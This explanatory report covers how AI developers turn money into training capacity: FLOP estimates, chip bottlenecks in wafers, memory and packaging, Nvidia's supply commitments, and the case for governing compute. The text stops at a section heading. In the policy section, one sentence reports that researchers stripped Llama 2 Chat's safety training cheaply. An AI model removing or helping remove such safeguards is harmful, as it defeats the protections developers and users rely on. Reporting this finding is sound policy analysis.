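# How AI developers turn money into training capacity: chip supply, lead times, prices and the policies that depend on them

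## Chips, training runs and why governments count computing power

A frontier AI model, meaning one at or near the best performance of its day, gains its abilities in a training run. Over weeks or months, a large group of specialized chips processes text, images or practice problems and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Developers order these chips from a handful of suppliers long before the run begins, so the delay between paying for chips and training on them matters to anyone who wants to predict, restrict or slow AI development.

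The chips are called accelerators and are built for the arithmetic of AI. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, a name kept from the video-game chips they descend from), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a single manufacturer in Taiwan makes almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI is a research organization that estimates how much computing power exists and who holds it.

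An accelerator has three main parts. The processor does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a set of stacked memory chips beside the processor, holds the model's numbers and delivers them fast enough to keep the processor busy. The package is the base that joins the processor and memory and carries signals between them. The H100 was the most widely used accelerator of 2023 and 2024. According to Nvidia's specifications, its memory holds 80 gigabytes and passes 3.35 terabytes a second to the processor, and the whole chip draws up to 700 watts.

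### The size of a training run

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip works, and the total over a whole run measures the run's size:

training computation = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak rate that an actual training run achieves. It always falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and parts fail.

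A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, could do 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second. At 40% utilization it does about 4 × 10^19. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the total is about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The run in this example is about 17 times as large.

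Two of the inputs need care, and the first is the peak rate. Nvidia advertises 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillions of FLOP/s) for the H100 in the 16-bit number format, twice the figure above. That rate applies only when many of the model's numbers are zeros in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. Glenn Lockwood's hardware notes list both this "sparse" rate and the ordinary "dense" rate of 989.4 teraFLOPS. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers also doubles the dense rate, so a FLOP count means little without the number format.

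The other is utilization, which outsiders mostly have to guess. Sastry and colleagues assumed 30%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35% for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict its data. Their figures are for the H800, which has the H100's peak rate but slower memory and slower links to other chips. For reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, they assumed lower utilization but gave two different ranges, 5 to 20% in the body of the article and 1 to 10% in the appendix. At 15% utilization, the run in the example would shrink from 3.4 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, though the chips and their cost would be the same.

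Developers can directly buy more chips and better ones, but a longer training run also takes calendar time, and higher utilization takes engineering. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training computation to more chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to faster chips.

### The size of a cluster

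Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate for dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reported in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the main designers had delivered more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

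Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications on paper. It leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both matter a great deal when a model serves users. A separate index, listed under November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, accounts for both. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), as measured by this index, grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times. The H100-equivalent is a better guide to capacity for training than for serving users, and even for training it doesn't measure how fully the chips are used.

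Electricity is a second measure of computing capacity, and often the only one available to outsiders, because developers seldom disclose their chips but do talk about megawatts and gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws roughly twice the combined power rating of its accelerators, because servers, networking and cooling also use power. At 700 watts per chip, a one-gigawatt site full of H100s would therefore hold about 700,000 of them. Newer chips do more computation per watt. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, ranks it as the largest known AI data center, at a time when the largest sites were approaching a gigawatt. A gigawatt of 2026 chips thus does about twice as much computation as a gigawatt of H100s, or more.

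If every chip in Colossus 2 worked on one run for 100 days at 40% utilization, the formula would give about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is a ceiling for the hardware, and developers rarely have a whole site free for one model.

### Training, inference and the companies involved

The same accelerator can be used for training and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, and Nvidia sells the H100 for both. Developers move one fleet of chips between research, training and inference, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates a single total for each developer. In 2024 OpenAI did all three in data centers that Microsoft owned. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference that year. Denain and Wu report that it spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D), of which only some $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The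 rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

Final training runs also took a minority of spending on R&D computing at two much smaller Chinese developers, which had to disclose their finances for stock-market listings. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The shares of FLOP are probably somewhat higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on computing for R&D in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference.

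The size of a fleet limits how large a training run its owner could attempt, but doesn't show how large a run the owner will make. This difference also matters for policy. A legal duty that depends on a model's training computation mostly concerns the final run, which is a small share of the total, while a restriction on chip sales constrains experiments, training and serving customers together.

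Training and inference have begun to overlap. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its training time producing answers, which is inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try many times, sometimes at a cost comparable to a small training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that monitors can currently tell training and inference apart by their computational signatures, but that this may get harder as the workloads become more alike.

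Turning a developer's budget into a running cluster involves several kinds of company. Chip designers such as Nvidia develop and sell accelerators. Foundries make the processors from those designs, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them for nearly all leading accelerators. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the HBM. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, build data centers and fill them with chips for their own use and for rent. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are newer companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. AI developers train the models and often own little of the hardware. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rented theirs in 2026. One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, designs TPUs, owns data centers, trains models and rents capacity to rival developers.

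### Why computing power attracts regulators

More training computation has reliably produced better models. Researchers describe this relationship with scaling laws, fitted curves in which a model's error on its training objective falls smoothly, following a power law, as model size, data and computation grow. The curves predict this error much better than they predict when a model will master a particular task. Still, the relationship is strong enough that a developer's access to chips gives a fair indication of what it can build.

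Computing power is also the input that governments can most easily control. Anyone can copy the other technical inputs, data and algorithms, at almost no cost once they are public. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and more than a dozen other institutions, argued that accelerators differ from data and algorithms in four ways.

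Large clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. A large data center can cover several football fields and needs permits and a grid connection. A determined owner might still hide one underground or inside another industrial plant. Even an inspector who finds the building learns little about the work inside, because most data centers also run ordinary software. To learn more, inspectors need the owner to report it, which raises privacy problems.

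Access to chips is excludable, which in economics means that the holder can keep others from using them. Anyone who wants to use accelerators must either possess them or rent time on them, and whoever holds the machines can disconnect them. A chip that is working for one customer cannot work for another at the same time.

Officials can measure computing power by counting chips and reading their speed, memory and networking off a data sheet. Export controls rely on the speed of the hardware. Laws that set a compute threshold rely on how much computation went into a particular model, and the field has not fully standardized how to count that.

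A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-center GPU design above 90%, and they cite an estimate that TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, can build. New suppliers need years and billions of dollars to enter. *The Closing Window* (2026) still describes the chain as extremely concentrated, including for memory, and judges new chips considerably easier to track than those buyers already hold. Policies that work through supply therefore mainly control chips that have not yet been delivered.

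Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could use these features to see who is able to train large models, steer chips toward some users and away from others, and enforce rules. They want oversight of development as well as of products because a finished model is hard to contain. Thieves can steal it, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training did.

They acknowledge the limits, some of which have grown since 2024. Algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, so reaching any given level of ability takes less computation and money every year. Better methods for splitting a training run across many sites would make large runs harder to detect. They answer that the most capable models will still need the most computation as long as scaling keeps improving performance, so regulators would keep control over the most advanced models even as they lost it over older abilities. This seems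 right, but it offers no protection from a dangerous ability that has become cheap to develop.

Some dangerous models may never need much computation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, took less than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 used. Small changes after training can matter too. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU. Restrictions also encourage evasion through smuggling, rented capacity or larger numbers of weaker chips, and over time they give the excluded country a reason to build its own supply chain. Even if restrictions work, reports on computing use could expose private data or trade secrets, and an authority that can switch off other people's chips could abuse that power. The nineteen authors disagree about which measures are desirable, and they call enforcement through the hardware itself "highly speculative".

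The growth of inference adds an objection that the 2024 paper only partly addresses. *Beyond Training* interprets the recent literature as converging on a modest role for training thresholds, as a first screen to select models for closer examination. This objection applies less to controls on chip supply, because inference also needs accelerators.

All of this leverage depends on the delay between spending money and having the capacity to train. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues observed that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders. Budgets have since grown enormously. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center still takes about two years to build. If chips arrived on the day a developer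 paid for them, governments would have almost no warning of a larger training run, and suppliers would have little control over which developers got chips first. How quickly can developers turn money into training capacity, and who can change that speed?

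## How an accelerator is made and which step limits output

An accelerator's processor and memory come from different factories, and a third kind of factory joins them. Each finished chip depends on all three, so the input in shortest supply limits output. How much extra output money can buy therefore depends on which input is short, and on whether its makers can redirect supply from other customers or must first build new plants.

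### From silicon wafer to server

The processor starts as a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. TSMC prints circuit patterns on it with light, layer by layer. The wafer is then cut into dozens of dies, the rectangles that become processors. Each generation of the printing process, called a node, is named in nanometers. The number is now mostly a label, but a lower one means a newer node that fits more circuitry into the same area. The leading accelerators of 2025 and 2026 come from TSMC's 5-nanometer family (which includes a "4-nanometer" version) or its 3-nanometer family.

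In the model behind its component study, Epoch AI places this step about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships. Its later *Methodology* assumes 10 weeks from when the wafer is finished, and its later *FAQ* gives 12. All three figures are manufacturing times and exclude any wait for a place in TSMC's schedule.

Yield, the share of dies that pass testing, is typically 50 to 85% at advanced nodes. It is lower for larger dies, which are more likely to contain a defect, and accelerator dies are among the largest. Companies need years of production to learn how to raise yields, which is one reason so few compete. Even the first version of TSMC's 3-nanometer process had yield problems and cost too much for the improvement it offered, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI assumes that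 TSMC has 85 to 95% of the world's capacity at 5 nanometers and below. Samsung and Intel are its only competitors.

Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is made by stacking eight or twelve dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and connecting them vertically. For HBM4, the generation that began shipping in volume in 2026, Nvidia wanted each data pin to carry about 11 gigabits a second, and the memory makers struggled to reach that speed at acceptable yields. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues judged SK Hynix and Samsung to be ahead of Micron.

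Once TSMC has finished a wafer, testing and cutting it takes another one to four weeks. Packaging begins about eight weeks before shipment, and the memory must arrive by then. TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between the processor and memory. A failed package is expensive because the processor and memory attached to it are scrapped too. Yields are 95 to 99% for the established version of CoWoS and somewhat lower for the newer one that Nvidia's Blackwell chips need.

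Interposers are also growing. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that TSMC already mass-produces CoWoS packages 5.5 times as large as the area a lithography machine can expose at once, with yields of at least 98%. A version planned for 2028 would be 14 times that exposure area and have room for up to 20 memory stacks. Still, packaging is the step where TSMC has the most substitutes. Firms such as ASE and Amkor have done CoWoS work, and Google and Amazon use Intel's rival process, EMIB, for some of their chips.

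After final testing, manufacturers install the accelerators in servers with host processors, network chips and ordinary memory. Epoch AI's component counts exclude these other parts, though some of them need capacity at the same factories. In Nvidia's Rubin-generation servers, the host processor and switch chips also use 3-nanometer wafers. Each host processor comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as its predecessor.

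### How Epoch AI estimated who uses what

Chip designers don't disclose how many accelerators they make or how many wafers these take, so Epoch AI worked backward from company accounts. To estimate the number of chips, it divided revenue by estimated selling prices, with assumptions about the mix of products. It added chips that Nvidia and AMD had built or started but not yet sold. The next step converted chips into components. For a processor with a single die, the formula is:

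wafers needed = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Suppose a wafer has room for 60 dies, 70% of the dies work and 97% of those are packaged successfully. Each wafer then gives about 41 finished chips, and a million chips take about 24,500 wafers. At Epoch AI's median price of $17,500 for a 5-nanometer wafer, the silicon costs about $430 per chip. The same method gives the packaging capacity needed from the size of the interposer, and the memory needed from the gigabytes on each chip.

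Epoch AI also had to estimate world supply. For processor wafers, it divided TSMC's published revenue from each node by a wafer price, then scaled the result up to account for TSMC's market share. For memory, it used Micron's statements that the HBM market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For packaging, it used analysts' figures because TSMC doesn't publish its capacity. It then shifted each supply figure back by the manufacturing lag, so that a chip shipped in March counts against the capacity that produced it the previous winter.

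Almost all of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each one a range and a most likely value. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every input, calculates the shares, and repeats this many times (10,000 in the later version). The published estimate is the median result, with an interval that contains 90% of the results. Because the simulation draws each input independently, the interval is too narrow if several guesses are wrong in the same direction for a common reason.

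The study found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers.

Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure for packaging, roughly 80 to 85%. Most of the difference comes from the dates covered. The explorer's quarterly estimates put the four companies' share at 98% in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded quickly, and the share fell to between 83 and 86% for the rest of the year. It averaged about 87% over 2025. The original study compared 2025 shipments with capacity from about November 2024 onward, which gave the tightest months more weight and probably explains much of the remaining difference.

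Epoch AI's figures rest on many guesses, but its annual totals agree fairly well with outside estimates. It puts Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 69%, and the research firm TrendForce puts it at 68%. In 2025 Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 chips that US export rules had stopped it from selling. Dividing that sum by Epoch AI's component cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports. Estimates of Google's packaging use in 2025 differ more. Epoch AI puts it at 81,000 wafers and the bank JP Morgan at 96,000, though JP Morgan's figure may include chips for other companies. Quarterly figures are less reliable, and Epoch AI itself considers its estimates for packaging in early 2025 and memory in late 2025 fragile.

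A high share also doesn't prove a shortage. HBM and CoWoS are used almost only for AI chips, so AI chip designers would take most of the supply even in a glut. Changes in the share over time, together with reports that suppliers had sold out, are better evidence. There is strong evidence of this kind for a packaging shortage around the turn of 2025. TSMC's chief executive was saying publicly that CoWoS had no spare capacity, and the four companies' share dropped as soon as capacity grew.

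### How the limit moved from packaging to memory to wafers

TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 by the end of 2025. Memory ran short as packaging capacity grew.

Much of the new demand for memory came from putting more of it on each chip. Nvidia's B300, which made up most of its sales by late 2025, has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 on the H100. A designer could therefore need more than three times as much memory to sell the same number of chips. Nvidia's HBM purchases nearly tripled in 2025, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the HBM market roughly doubled.

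At the same time, US controls that took effect in December 2024 removed Chinese companies as a large buyer of HBM. Those companies had been stockpiling it in advance, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month. American designers quickly bought the supply that the controls freed. The share of the world's HBM going to the four companies rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025.

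In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues argued that the main limit had moved again, to TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers. Nvidia, Google and Amazon were moving their newest accelerators to that node at about the same time, and AMD was already using it. Until then, chips for phones and PCs had filled most of the node's capacity. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC had been slow to react. Demand for AI chips surged from late 2022, but the company's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

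The 12% and 60% figures are not directly comparable. Epoch AI's figure covers accelerators alone, as a share of 3- and 5-nanometer wafers combined, while the SemiAnalysis figure covers only 3-nanometer wafers and includes host processors and network chips. Even so, the share is clearly rising, and Epoch AI also expects wafers to become a more serious constraint as Nvidia moves to 3 nanometers.

The two organizations differ over memory. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that the memory bottleneck would probably last through 2027, while SemiAnalysis ranked wafers as the biggest constraint and memory as the next. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because an increase in only one of the two inputs would have given developers few extra accelerators. Chiam and colleagues point out that if phone makers gave up 3-nanometer wafers, chip designers would soon need more HBM to go with them. By October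 2026 SK Hynix was saying that demand for its HBM was twice what it could deliver, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026).

Packaging was still tight by then but easing, according to SemiAnalysis, which adds that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it can't supply. In October, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that even large yearly expansions of CoWoS still could not fully meet demand, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026).

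### What the components cost

The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Memory accounted for nearly $20 billion of the increase. The table gives Epoch AI's explorer estimates. The processor share in its 2025 totals is slightly below the original study's 12%.

| Component | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2025 | Four companies' share of world supply, 2025 |
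|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | about 90% |
| Packaging (CoWoS) | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | about 87% |
| Processor wafers | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | about 10% |
| Other parts of the chip | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | no estimate |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | |

Memory's share of component cost rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, which Epoch AI rounds to about two-thirds. Epoch AI's estimate for the later quarter ranges from 60 to 67% if only the cost of memory varies, and from 54 to 73% if every component is at an unfavorable extreme.

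These sums are small next to what developers pay. Epoch AI estimates that the components of an H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, cost $3,480 in total, while accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Designers could therefore pay far more for a scarce part and still profit from the chip. Memory makers are taking advantage of this. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that Micron's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, reached 87% in the quarter to early September. The bank Macquarie expects HBM prices to more than double in 2027, according to UDN's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026). With the component mix of late 2025, a doubling would raise the cost of making an accelerator by about 63%.

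### Outbidding other buyers or waiting for factories

When an input has other users, a chip designer can get more of it by paying more. This was true of advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025. TSMC's lines were busy, but most of the output went into phones, PCs and network equipment, and AI companies could outbid those customers. TSMC also had reason to favor AI companies, because accelerators bring in more revenue per chip than phone processors and have driven most of TSMC's growth.

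Chiam and colleagues calculated that if TSMC moved 5% of the 437,000 3-nanometer wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to accelerators, it could make about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more of Google's TPUv7. Moving 25% would allow about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs, if memory and packaging were available. They thought TSMC was likely to move some wafers, because expensive memory was raising phone prices and reducing demand for phones.

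Outbidding other buyers can free up only so much capacity, however. Once AI takes 86% of 3-nanometer output, only 14% is left for other uses, and much of the phone industry will have moved to the 2-nanometer node. AI chip designers then compete mostly with each other. One developer can still get more accelerators by paying more, but its rivals get fewer.

Packaging and HBM reached that point earlier because nearly all of their output already went into AI chips. Manufacturers could increase supply only by building more capacity. To get more HBM, some customers offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines to equip them, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI.

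Memory makers can increase HBM output by moving DRAM wafers from other products, such as phone memory. But a gigabit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM, and a gigabit of HBM4 takes nearly four times as much. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free an amount of ordinary DRAM equal, in gigabits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. The same wafers would meet only about 20 to 27% of that demand if they were used for HBM. SemiAnalysis expected a smaller fall in shipments, of 10 to 15%.

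The makers also had little reason to switch from ordinary DRAM to HBM, because ordinary DRAM became so expensive in 2026 that its margins were close to those on HBM, or better. SemiAnalysis predicted that customers would have to pay more for HBM in the 2027 contracts to change this, and so far that looks right. In October Micron said that customers had signed up for most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices, which would narrow the gap in margins, according to UDN's *美光：2027、2028年記憶體更缺 客戶長約卡位、銅鑼廠明年出貨* (2026).

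### How long new capacity takes

A new fab, or chip factory, takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach mass production. Wei gave these figures in April 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. He was responding to Elon Musk's plan to build his own fabs, so he had some interest in making the business sound difficult.

TSMC itself can apparently move faster. It had broken with habit by the spring of 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) quotes Wei as saying that the company normally adds no capacity to a node that has reached its target, but that it would now expand 3-nanometer production. The schedule in October, as NOWnews reports it, was:

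- a new 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan, in mass production in the first half of 2027
- the second fab in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027
- a further Tainan fab in the first half of 2028
- the second fab in Japan, also 3-nanometer, during 2028

The additional Tainan fab would start production less than two years after that announcement. Building on an established site may save time, or TSMC may have begun preparing well before the announcement. The Arizona fab is a better guide to the later stages. In October 2026, the building was complete and TSMC was installing equipment, but production was still at least nine months away. Turning processors into finished accelerators takes about 16 more weeks, so processors from a wafer that the new Tainan fab completes in May 2027 would ship in accelerators around late summer.

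To increase output sooner, TSMC is converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3 nanometers and moving some production steps to other fabs. SemiAnalysis expected these measures to push 3-nanometer output above the lines' nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. It also expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years because the company first has to build cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made.

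Memory plants face the same delay. Micron raised its planned spending for the following year when it reported results at the end of September 2026. Its chief executive said most of the extra money is for construction, and most of that will help speed up cleanroom space for late 2028 and beyond, in a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). Money committed in 2026 thus adds floor space about two years later, and a new memory fab then takes several quarters to build up its output. Any new capacity before 2028 has to come from projects already well advanced. Micron expects its Tongluo plant in Taiwan to ship meaningful volumes from mid-2027 and a plant in Singapore for packaging HBM to start in early 2027. SK Hynix planned to have its M15X site at full output by the end of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden*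 (2026).

TSMC has expanded packaging much faster than this. Its CoWoS capacity more than doubled in 2024 and nearly doubled again in 2025, and analysts expected 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Outside firms can also take some of the overflow, so packaging is the least likely of the three to limit output for years.

### What the manufacturers expect for 2027 and 2028

In October, TSMC kept its 2026 capital budget at $60 to 64 billion and said it would spend more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It expects its 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027. At first, this should help accelerator production indirectly, as phone chips move off the 3-nanometer lines. But Wei said the gap between AI supply and demand remained large, according to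 UDN's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026).

Among the memory makers, Micron expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 and can't yet see when supply will catch up with demand. Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and expects the chip market to stay tight through 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). Samsung expects this even with a 62% increase in its chip division's capital spending in 2026. SK Hynix (2026) forecasts a shortage through 2030.

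All three companies profit when customers believe that memory will stay scarce, because customers who fear missing out are more likely to sign long contracts at high prices. SK Hynix says its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes volumes still under discussion with customers as well as volumes under contract (quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). Signed long-term agreements cover just over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The forecasts for 2029 and 2030 depend on AI spending continuing to grow, and the memory industry has misjudged demand before. The case for a shortage in 2027 and most of 2028 is much stronger, because it also rests on how long factories take to build. New factories probably can't end the shortage in those years, though a sharp fall in demand could.

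## How developers reserve and finance chips

Because memory and advanced wafers are scarce, a developer that wants accelerators in 2028 needs someone to reserve the parts in 2026. Nvidia commits to buy memory and manufacturing capacity, cloud companies commit to buy Nvidia's chips, and developers commit to rent those chips for years. Banks and investment funds then lend against the rental contracts. If one company breaks its commitment, another may be left with parts, chips or buildings that no one will pay for.

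Company statements about these deals often mix plans with facts. Announced capacity is what companies say they intend to install. Contracted capacity is what they must legally supply or pay for. Delivered capacity is the chips that have reached the customer, and only those can train a model.

### What Nvidia has promised its suppliers

A supply commitment is a chip company's promise to buy components or manufacturing capacity in the future. NVIDIA reported $50.3 billion of these commitments in October 2025. The total reached $119 billion at the end of April 2026, $279 billion in late July and $390 billion on October 25, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia attributed both of the last two increases mainly to memory, which it now buys under multiyear contracts. Its fiscal year ends in late January, so the payments fall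 due as follows:

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Approximate dates | Commitments due |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | to January 2027 | $69 billion |
| 2028 | February 2027 to January 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | February 2028 to January 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | from February 2029 | $26 billion |

The commitments are also now due over a longer period. In October 2025, nearly all of the $50.3 billion was due within 15 months. A year later, the total was much larger, and 30% of it was due more than 15 months out.

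Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028. Combined with its results so far and its forecast for the current quarter, that implies sales of roughly $740 billion. At the profit margins it expects, those sales would cost about $200 billion to produce. Its commitments due that year total $203 billion, so it seems to have contracted for nearly everything it plans to build. The match is approximate because Nvidia pays for some parts well before it sells the chips that contain them. For fiscal 2029 it has contracted for less than half as much, so other chip designers can still compete for more of that year's supply.

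Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and since November its interim chief executive, said in August that these commitments gave the company confidence in its growth forecast. The commitments also give suppliers a reason to build new factories. In November she indicated that Nvidia could also offer suppliers prepayments or other financial help to expand sooner. Such help can start construction earlier, but a new plant still takes years to build. Each long contract also leaves less memory for Google, AMD and Amazon.

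The risk is that Nvidia still has to pay if its customers stop buying. This has happened with one product, the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China. In early 2025 the US government began requiring a license to sell it. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter for unsold H20 inventory and components it was still obliged to buy, according to Game Industry Library (2025). By that autumn it had sold only about $50 million of the chips under license. The purchase obligations would explain why the charge exceeds the $1.9 billion of chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

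Nvidia could survive a much larger loss. If a tenth of its current commitments became worthless, it would lose $39 billion, or about 60% of the $65.3 billion profit it earned in the quarter to October. Losing half of them would cost about nine months' profit at that rate, and a fall in demand large enough to cause such a loss would also reduce profits.

### Who gets scarce chips

In August, customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's sales would double in the next fiscal year, but the company had parts for only about 70% growth, according to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). On those figures, about 15% of forecast demand would go unmet. The true gap may be smaller, because buyers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need. In November, Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75%, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing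 capacity. Kress still said demand far exceeded supply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*.

Nvidia has no public formula for allocating scarce chips among its customers. In February 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to data centers that weren't ready for them.

Ordering early or in large quantities helps developers secure chips. By the time Nvidia began shipping its Vera Rubin systems in August 2026, every major hyperscaler, AI cloud and server maker had placed orders. An early order can also lock in the price. In late 2026, Nvidia absorbed higher component costs to honor the prices in existing orders.

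Good credit lets a buyer pay later. Nvidia gave some large customers with investment-grade ratings (which signal a low risk of default) extra time to pay for orders that would ship over several quarters. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) pointed out that Nvidia's average time to collect payment rose from 45 to 60 days. Nvidia reported that unpaid customer bills grew from $38.5 billion in January to $63.1 billion in July. A young company without such a rating is more likely to need a deposit or a guarantor. Prepayment therefore mostly substitutes for a credit record, and the richest buyers may not need it.

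A buyer also needs somewhere to put the chips. Huang said that customers must secure "land, power, and shell" (the shell is the building without its computers), often two or three years ahead. SiliconANGLE advises ordinary companies to plan on the same timescale. It recommends multiyear allocation commitments, contracts that name a quantity, and an agreed fallback, such as Blackwell chips if Rubin is unavailable. A newly funded developer with no site and no credit rating is in a weak position to buy chips at any price, but it can rent them from a company that has both.

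In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-center products, or 56% of the total. Neoclouds, AI developers, governments and other businesses bought the remaining $47.5 billion. Sales to these buyers grew 195% in a year, compared with 71% for the hyperscalers. These figures classify sales by buyer, but the chips are often used by someone else. Hyperscalers rent some capacity from neoclouds, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent from both. The split is also weak evidence of whether Nvidia favors either group, because hyperscalers can fill part of their needs with chips of their own design.

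### Buying and renting

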